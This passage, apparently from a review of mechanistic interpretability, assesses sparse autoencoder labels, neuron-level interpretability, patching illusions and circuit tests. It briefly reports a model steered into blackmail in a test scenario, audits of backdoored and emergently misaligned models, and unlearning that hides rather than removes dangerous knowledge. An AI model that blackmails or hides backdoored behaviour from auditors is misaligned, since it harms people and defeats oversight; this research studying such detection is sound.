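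Other latents didn't match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent labelled as being about Morocco also responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly about drinks such as wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison".

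Layer 18 had five latents with labels about coffee. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted its label especially well, such as "WiFi" for the latent about café culture. The intended latent was the most active on only two of the five lists. Steering was also unreliable. Slightly strengthening a tennis latent changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model produced text about tennis only when they doubled the strength.

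Ronge and colleagues tested a small number of latents and say that their examples aren't representative, so the study can't show how common such failures are. It also mixes failures of labels with failures of latents. For example, the "coff" latent may well match something the model uses, even though its label is wrong. The latent is in layer 29, close to the output, where the model selects the next piece of a word, so a feature for words beginning with "coff" would not be surprising there. Suppressing the latent had the effect that this description predicts.

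Ronge and colleagues found a latent that was labelled as being about climate change but was active on 97% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that latents active on a large share of tokens can reflect real computations, such as tracking a token's position in the text. If the climate latent is one of these, its label is wrong but the latent still reflects something the model computes.

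### What a non-unique dictionary can still show

Two dictionaries can divide up the same activations differently and both still be informative about the model. One check is whether matching latents from separate runs have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li removed a latent, separately removed its closest match from another run, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first latent.

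Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None passed when the other SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches. Unlike the probing scores, this test therefore separates learned directions from random ones. The evidence comes from image models. Because the pass rate varies so widely, researchers can't assume that a given latent would pass, but they can test the ones they rely on.

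Researchers can also select for stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most often, and briefly trained a dictionary starting from those. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. This method requires several training runs instead of one, and it doesn't remove errors that all the runs share.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that people should treat an SAE's dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. This is a serious problem for enumerative safety, which needs such a list. If a dictionary has no latent for a dangerous concept, an SAE with a different seed or a larger dictionary might have had one, or the concept might be so rare that every SAE would miss it.

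Claims about particular latents don't depend on the list in the same way. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyme, and it would have done so even if another dictionary had divided the concept differently. The intervention is evidence that the model used something in those directions. The dictionary alone isn't enough to determine whether "rabbit" is the best description of it.

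## Whether single neurons are a better unit

Neurons avoid several of the problems with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They are part of the model, so finding them doesn't require choosing a dictionary size or random seed. Together they contain everything an MLP layer computes, so there is no reconstruction error. Researchers turned to SAEs because most neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons and can study a network directly, without training a second model to interpret it.

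### The cat and the car

Much of that evidence came from Inception v1, the image classifier with a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata was one of the researchers who first presented it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's article about the essay, his new explanation is that the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the neuron detects one feature, and it seemed to detect two because people described it by the objects in the pictures.

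Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there temporarily, so that later neurons could recover it from a combination of the dog neurons. The circuit became the original example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no published one.

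The last layer of Inception v1 was a bigger obstacle, because almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata blames the architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools, which made the result look even worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret.

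He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a better test of superposition than either rereading. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should do this the most. Instead, their neurons stood for broader concepts. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had several neurons for particular kinds.

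This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for Inception v1, though it depends on Cammarata's judgement of which neurons are interpretable. It is weaker evidence about other networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet's architecture may be the cause there too, but establishing that would take another retraining experiment.

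### Why a neuron's sign matters

Llama, Qwen and many other current language models use a type of neuron called SwiGLU, which is more complicated than the ReLU neuron. It compares the incoming vector x with two learned patterns, a gate g and a second pattern u, and multiplies the results:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(a) = a / (1 + e^(−a))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed output vector, w, to the residual stream. There are four cases:

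| g · x | u · x | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | adds a lot of w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | subtracts a lot of w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | subtracts a little of w |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | adds a little of w |

The gate mostly controls whether the neuron does anything, and when the gate is open, the sign of u · x controls the direction of its effect. For example, a neuron's gate might open on the subject of a sentence, with u · x positive for singular subjects and negative for plural ones. The neuron could then make "has" more likely after singular subjects and "have" more likely after plural ones. Someone who looked at its strongest activations without regard to sign would find both cases mixed together, and someone who looked only at positive activations would miss the plural ones.

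*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. The neuron promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector w. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

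Cammarata therefore counts each sign of a neuron's activation separately and calls it a pole. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative has two clean poles, though it would be polysemantic by the usual definition. This seems reasonable, since the two poles push the residual stream in opposite directions.

### The 90% estimate

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

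It's hard to say how much of that difference comes from better models and how much from better tools or a different way of counting. The distinction between positive and negative activations can't explain all of the earlier pessimism, because the neurons in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied used a ReLU, so they were never negative, and their median interpretability score was still 0. But Bricken and colleagues scored examples from the whole range of activation strengths, and Cammarata says his figure depends heavily on how far into the weak activations one goes. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people connected with him. Looking only at strong activations, in small samples, Cammarata puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. He added an overall number partly because early readers felt lost without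 one, and he advises against relying on its exact value.

He thinks most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first responds to one thing, then during training comes to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might conclude that it responded to two unrelated things. Labelling tools can also make a neuron look polysemantic. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things because the tool used only the preceding text, and in many of the puzzling cases the neuron was active because the next word was "boat".

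One concern is that a clever person can find a connection between almost any two things after the fact. If a V shape is enough to unite cats and cars, it isn't clear what would count as an arbitrary mixture. Watching a neuron develop helps, because it shows the order of the steps. But to judge the 90% figure, we would need to know how often the same procedure finds "one main job" in something that has none.

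### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem by starting from behaviour instead of labels. It examines how many neurons a model needs to make a verb agree with its subject, and whether fewer SAE latents would be enough.

After "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to rank units by their influence on m and kept only the top few, setting the rest to their average values. They then measured on 40 new pairs how much of the preference survived:

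faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" here means every unit is at its average. If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.8 and "nothing" scores 0, faithfulness is 0.95. A reverse test ablated only the circuit to check that the preference disappeared.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of SAE latents did about as well. The researchers got similar results on two Gemma models.

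Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because some researchers had treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. The MLP's second weight matrix mixes the real neurons together to produce that output, so its coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Circuits in those coordinates needed about 100 times as many units.

The other reason was a noisy way of estimating influence. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for the given input, so that influences add up. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two numbers. If they are 3 and 2, the product is 6, and giving each number full credit would count 12 in total, so RelP splits the credit equally and gives each number 3. The researchers used this simplified version of the model only to choose the neurons and ran the final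 tests on the original model.

They also question the comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, whose attribution graphs were worse with neurons than with transcoder latents. Ameisen and colleagues selected those neurons by how active they were, not by how much they influenced the answer, so the comparison doesn't show how neurons would do with the same tracing method.

Subject-verb agreement is a very simple task, so the researchers also tested questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Anthropic had used transcoders to study the same task in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Llama, Arora and colleagues traced the answer "Austin" to 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When the researchers suppressed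 the "Texas" group, Llama named the capital of another state.

Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. This test was lenient, because the researchers chose a separate strength for each group, anywhere from −4 to 4 times its normal activity. A stricter test changed only one neuron from the "say a capital" group, using strengths between 0 and 2. On most of the 50 questions in their dataset, this could still switch the answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

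Other groups have started to build on the result. For example, Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* describes a steering method that finds the neurons associated with a behaviour by comparing texts that show the behaviour with texts that don't.

### Strong activations and short descriptions

Cammarata can justify ignoring weak activations only with evidence that the model mostly works without them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata is a co-author, and the whole team works at Goodfire. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, and the model's average prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

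However, the 2.9% rise in loss is an average, so the weak activations could be unimportant for almost all tokens and still essential for a few. Suppose the loss starts at 2, so the rise adds 0.058 per token. If the whole increase fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the probability the model gives the correct token would fall by a factor of about 330 (e^5.8 ≈ 330).

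The 92.2% also leaves out the model's shared expert, which is active on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched, as inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. With the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough to stay within the same 2.9%. That is still sparse, but inneratom-ai found that models without experts keep a larger share, and that the number of neurons needed per token rises as models grow.

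Neurons inside an expert may look more readable than they are because they receive only the tokens that the router sends there. If the router sent one expert nothing but computer code, every neuron in that expert would look like a code neuron. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. Neurons looked almost as selective within those clusters, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The Qwen model may differ because its router depends much less on which word a token is, but nobody has run this check on it yet.

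Tigges and colleagues next asked how many roles a neuron has. They traced which parts of the model drive each neuron and which parts use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. There are exceptions (a neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes), and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also ran random directions through the analysis as a baseline, which is the right kind of control for checking whether the method would find a single role in anything.

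AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, though, because random text is usually about something unrelated. The description "about Colorado" helps a model distinguish text about Colorado from text about cooking, but not necessarily from text about Utah.

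A harder test used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers ablated the neuron, substituted the predicted values, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. When the neuron was strongly active, the predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is impressive for a short description, and it is better evidence than a label that merely sounds right, because wrong predictions would have left the damage unrepaired or made it worse. Descriptions also helped produce new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

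### What neurons add, and what that is good for

Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. They read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, a linear map that translates a vector from the middle of the model into the concepts it represents. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Neurons score better on this measure than on the usual one. The "John" neuron is active on two unrelated subjects, password cracking and Bible study, but it counts as clean because it contributes the same thing in both. That is the right way to count when explaining why the model wrote "John", but not when building a monitor, because an alarm based on this neuron couldn't distinguish the two subjects.

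They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that holds up, a researcher could compare neurons in different layers without working out a new code for each layer. Facts were spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the spread doesn't make the fact unreadable.

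*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests neurons on safety tasks in open models. The researchers or a Claude agent picked neurons for a concept by looking at the passages that activate them, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readings, without training or labelled examples. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally did better than keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than trained classifiers. SAE probes had also done worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent, so for this task a team with labelled examples is still better off training a probe. As steering directions, however, the neurons did about as well as trained methods.

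Neurons can also help when nobody knows what to look for. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model (one that had received further training) with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Neurons are easy to match because each keeps its position in the network, whereas the features of two separately trained SAEs might not line up. The models had known flaws, including backdoors (behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present) and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, apparently because fine-tuning tends to reuse neurons' existing functions. The method requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

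They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, a complaint Nanda had already made about "unlearning". The neurons help to show how the methods hide it.

### Whether this answers the critics

The essay got a lot of attention, some of it commercial. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a possible acquisition or partnership. Researchers were divided. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Potts said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand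 less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and complained that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting, but it didn't change his views much.

All of them responded to the essay before the November studies appeared. The claim that many neurons are readable is no longer just a "hunch". Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap reached compatible conclusions on different models, and Arora and colleagues had already shown that neurons can match SAEs as units for tracing a behaviour. The 90% figure is still a preliminary estimate, which inneratom-ai plan to test with a labelling study.

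Hilton's objection mostly still stands, because 90% is the share of poles with one main job, while 0.01% is the share of the model's workings that anyone understands. A person could know what every word in a legal contract means and still not know who owes what to whom. In the Dallas example, Llama needed 257 influential neurons to answer a simple geography question, and the researchers' explanation used 23 of them. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

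Neurons also cover only the MLP layers. RelP holds attention patterns fixed, as attribution graphs do, so neither method can explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Clean neurons also wouldn't get rid of superposition everywhere. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their concepts must overlap there unless the neurons represent no more than 4,096 independent concepts. Probes and other methods that read the residual stream still have to deal with directions that don't line up with single coordinates.

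Cammarata accepts some of this. He says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it's an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. This is important for safety because a plan to deceive someone might consist of many neurons that each seem innocent when described alone, such as one for what the user believes and one for what the user wants to hear.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different problem. People wanted interpretability in the first place because large models can do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron's description comes from the text that researchers happened to run through the model. The passages that Tigges and colleagues wrote to activate neurons more strongly than any existing text go some way towards meeting this, because the descriptions held up beyond the original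 data. But those passages were written to fit the descriptions. They can't reveal a second job that the description doesn't mention and the corpus never triggered.

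## How an interpretation can be tested

Sharkey and colleagues list three steps for taking a network apart: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. A false description can pass many of the usual tests, including some that change the model. The weakest tests rely only on when a part is active.

### Predicting activations from a description

In detection scoring, a language model reads a latent's description and a set of passages, then tries to pick out the passages on which the latent is active. In simulation scoring, it predicts how active the latent is on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values. A high score means the description fits the latent's activity on the tested text. It doesn't mean that the model being studied uses the latent, or even that it has learned anything, since Heap and colleagues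 got good scores from networks with random weights.

A description can also do well on such tests and still be far too imprecise to replace the latent. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to replace an SAE's encoder with descriptions of its latents. A language model was given the text and the descriptions and predicted which latents should be active and how strongly. The SAE's decoder then rebuilt the activation from those predictions. If the descriptions were good enough, the original model would behave almost as it does with the ordinary SAE. In preliminary experiments, the replacement almost completely destroyed the model's performance.

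The SAE had about 131,000 latents, of which around 50 were active at any one time. Using the descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B correctly labeled 42% of the active latents and about 90% of the inactive ones. The other 10% of the inactive latents comes to about 13,000, so a list of the latents it labeled active would contain about 21 that were active and 13,000 that weren't. To get the false alarms down to 50, the language model would have to label 99.96% of the inactive latents correctly.

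Its predictions of how strongly each latent was active were also poor, with a correlation of about 0.2 at best. A model with 70 billion parameters recognized only slightly more of the active latents (44%). Writing the descriptions from examples across the whole range of activation strengths helped more. Recognition fell from 42% to 34% of active latents when the descriptions were based only on the strongest examples, which supports the complaint that top passages produce misleading labels.

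Newer descriptions may do better, since those of Tigges and colleagues predicted strong neuron activations well. But a single neuron is much easier to predict than a whole encoder, because predicting an encoder requires descriptions that are right about every latent at once, and mostly about when latents are inactive.

### Latents that are active but have no effect

Even a perfect prediction of when a latent is active wouldn't show what the latent does. Anthropic's May 2026 research updates describe two latents that look almost identical. Both are active on the word "green", mostly in computer code, and the tokens they directly promote all relate to green. Both were active when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

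The two latents had different effects because they influence different latents later in the model. The one that affected the answer feeds into latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other mainly feeds into latents for hexadecimal colour codes, the strings of digits and letters that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing the second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). A latent can therefore be active and correctly labelled "green" but have no effect on the answer, because the parts of the model that would use it aren't involved in that prompt.

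The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a particular prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents by how likely each was to be the one that did. A score of 0 means the right latent always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the passages that most strongly activate each latent, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the latents' later connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the tokens they promote improved it to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but most labels are written from the same kind of passages, which helped Claude little here.

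Researchers steered Claude Haiku 4.5 with several latents related to desperation in a test scenario. One of them made the model resort to blackmail, but the others did not. Based on the latents' connections, the researchers think that this one is about acting on desperation and the others are about discussing it.

A latent that affects the output may still affect it differently in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. They compared the SAE's full reconstruction with the same reconstruction minus that latent, to avoid mistaking the SAE's ordinary errors for the latent's effect. Few latents changed the scores in the same direction every time. Latents tied to fixed facts, such as which country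 a city is in, had more orderly effects, though usually along several directions. Latents associated with operations such as copying mostly had scattered effects.

A latent that helps the model copy whichever word followed a phrase earlier in the text should promote "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in another. A steering test that required the same effect in every prompt would wrongly reject an accurate description of this latent. Interventions can therefore produce false failures as well as false passes.

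### How a patch can create the effect it seems to find

Patching seems like a much stronger test, because it replaces part of an activation with a value that the model really computed on another input. Researchers often patch along a single direction. If a is the activation on the other input, b is the activation on the current one and v is a direction of length 1, then

patched activation = b + [(a − b) · v] v

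This gives b the same value as a along v and leaves the rest of b unchanged. Researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a suitable direction. They choose a variable they think the model computes, then train a direction until patching along it changes the output as changing the variable would.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. Given an input x, the units have the values

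h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The network simply outputs its input, and it does so through h₃. Nothing reads h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. The table shows what happens when the input is 3 and the patch comes from a run with input 5.

| Patch | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h₃ | (3, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |
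| h₂ | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | (4, 1, 3) | 5 |
| All of h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |

Patching the diagonal produces exactly the same output as patching h₃, although the network doesn't use the diagonal to compute its answer. The two runs differ along the diagonal only because of h₁, which doesn't affect the output. But the patch writes half of that difference into h₂, which does, and so activates a dormant pathway that no ordinary input uses. The bottom row shows that the diagonal's apparent role is an illusion, since replacing both units completely has no effect when h₂ is zero in both runs.

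The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model does this partly by tracking which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction carrying the name order, both in that MLP and in the residual stream. They measured how much patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction would make the two names equally likely, and a larger reduction would make the wrong name more likely.

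| Patch | Reduction in preference |
| --- | --- |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers took out the part of the direction that can't influence the output. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in the same check, so DAS can also find directions that the model uses.

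The illusion can arise in many ways in an MLP layer. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues think the same mechanism helps explain why researchers can edit a "fact" in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the definition is so broad that it can count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The objection to the definition has some merit, because if three-quarters of the dimensions in a layer are disconnected, even a direction that the model really uses will probably have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues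 also concede that the distinction is somewhat artificial in their toy network, since rotating the hidden units can make the diagonal take the role of h₃. A disconnected part is therefore a reason for suspicion, but checking how much of the effect remains without it is more informative.

### Testing a whole circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components hypothesised to carry out a task. Researchers usually test its faithfulness by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, as Arora and colleagues did for subject-verb agreement. A faithful circuit is enough to produce the behaviour under the test conditions.

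The result of an ablation can depend on the value that replaces the component's output. Suppose one component always outputs 5, and a later one works only if it receives more than 3. If researchers set the first component's output to zero, the behaviour disappears, so the component seems essential. If they set it to its average, which is also 5, nothing changes, and they can leave the component out of the circuit. Both results are correct, because the behaviour needs the component's output but doesn't need it to vary with the input.

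A circuit can also be faithful but leave out half of the mechanism. If a model has two separate paths, A and B, and either is enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit containing only A gets a perfect faithfulness score. But if the behaviour is dangerous, switching off that circuit won't stop it, because B will still produce it.

Tests of completeness look for such omissions. The simplest is to remove the circuit from the full model and check that the behaviour disappears. A more thorough test removes the same parts from both the circuit and the full model and compares the damage. In the example, removing A would leave the circuit empty, while the full model would still answer correctly. Researchers could remove more than a million combinations of parts from a 20-part circuit, so in practice they test only some. A false explanation can pass if it fails only on combinations they didn't try.

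Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests what each part of the circuit is doing. Researchers state which differences between inputs each part should ignore, then replace its activations with activations from other inputs that differ only in those ways. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a group of neurons tracks only whether the subject is singular or plural. If so, replacing their activations on "The secretaries near the cars" with those from "The dogs behind the house" should not affect the verb. If the neurons also track the nearest noun, the swap should sometimes cause mistakes.

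The more specific a hypothesis is, the harder this test is to pass. A hypothesis that every part of the model depends on every word of the input allows no replacements, so the model runs unchanged and the hypothesis passes. The score is also usually an average over prompts. If the swaps raise the model's preference for the right verb by 2 on half of the prompts and lower it by 2 on the other half, the average doesn't change, even though the hypothesis is wrong about every prompt.

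### When several explanations pass

Even perfect scores wouldn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list and test the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, a function that is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

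A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to work out "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second false. Another is to work out "A without B" and "B without A", then check whether either is true. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so it seems that a test on the network's internals should show which one it uses.

Testing an interpretation is harder than it sounds, because two different interpretations can fit a neuron's activations perfectly. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is A + B, where each input is 0 or 1. The activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", but "A and B" if the cutoff is 1.5.

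In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits that gave the right answer on every input in their test. Each circuit could be interpreted as logical operations in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each could be implemented. They found 159 perfect matches under patching, including matches for both algorithms.

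Larger networks had many more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks, so the same effect could reduce the number of explanations for them, but nobody has shown by how much.

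Some of these explanations don't conflict in a way that matters. The neuron in the example computes a count, and "or" and "and" are both simplifications of it. Méloux and colleagues also point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is less reassuring for safety, because two explanations can make the same predictions for every tested prompt and different predictions for an untested one.

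Explanations become even easier to find if researchers allow any mathematical relationship between the network and the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task can then be matched to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

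If a layer's activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can look up what the algorithm would do with that input and move the activations to whatever point makes the network give the required answer. The match is perfect because the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

The researchers also trained such maps on the task with Mary and John. They got perfect scores on held-out sentences even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all, so the problem also occurs in practice. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable map can be learned from limited data, and in a simpler experiment, one algorithm scored only about 50% with every map they tried.

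The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained. This restriction assumes that models store the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for that assumption, reporting no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly.

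Linear maps can still produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that no competent English speaker follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("The woman next to the counter are"). Pythia-1B, a small open model, doesn't follow this rule either. But it has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The researchers found a linear map that links the two, so that patching in a feminine subject makes a plural verb more likely. This map was only slightly more flexible than the rotations that DAS normally uses.

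The model may use the gender direction for other purposes, such as choosing between "he" and "she", unlike the disconnected direction in the patching illusion. Checking for disconnected parts might therefore miss the problem. Instead, the researchers moved activations to many points in the plane they had found with the map and recorded the output at each. For the false rule, the activations of real prompts all lay in a region where the output stayed the same. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the activations of singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those of plural prompts lay in the region that produces plural verbs.

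### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers specify which quantity would answer their question before they choose a test. They distinguish associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened on the same prompt if something inside the model had been different. An association can't establish the effect of an intervention, and an average effect can't establish what would have happened on a particular prompt.

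They work through several cases in which researchers tend to conclude too much:

| Result | Tempting conclusion | What else it would take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patching some components changes a behaviour | They are the mechanism | Evidence that the behaviour depends on them, and that no other components would do as well |
| An SAE reconstructs activations well and its labels score well | Its latents match the model's concepts | Conditions that rule out other dictionaries, such as data in which the concepts vary separately |
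| Adding a direction makes the model more polite | The model represents politeness there | The same effect on other kinds of text, little effect on unrelated behaviour, and predictable results when combined with other changes |

Researchers can easily overlook the need for data in which concepts vary separately. If every positive review in a dataset is about films and every negative one is about restaurants, analysis of that dataset cannot show whether a direction represents sentiment or topic. They would have to add negative film reviews or positive restaurant reviews to distinguish the two.

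Counterfactuals are easier to study in a neural network than in most sciences. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient on the same day, but a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a change to the network. Changing only the thing in question is harder. Removing a "refusal" direction might also remove information about danger or politeness, in which case the result wouldn't show the effect of removing refusal alone.

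The evidence Joshi and colleagues ask for depends on the case. A classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts can work without anyone identifying the individual concepts behind it, but editing one piece of knowledge requires more precision. They also apply their standard to the pragmatic approach of Nanda and colleagues. They argue that success on a practical task is a good guide to other situations only if the task rules out internal explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere.

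### Tests with known answers

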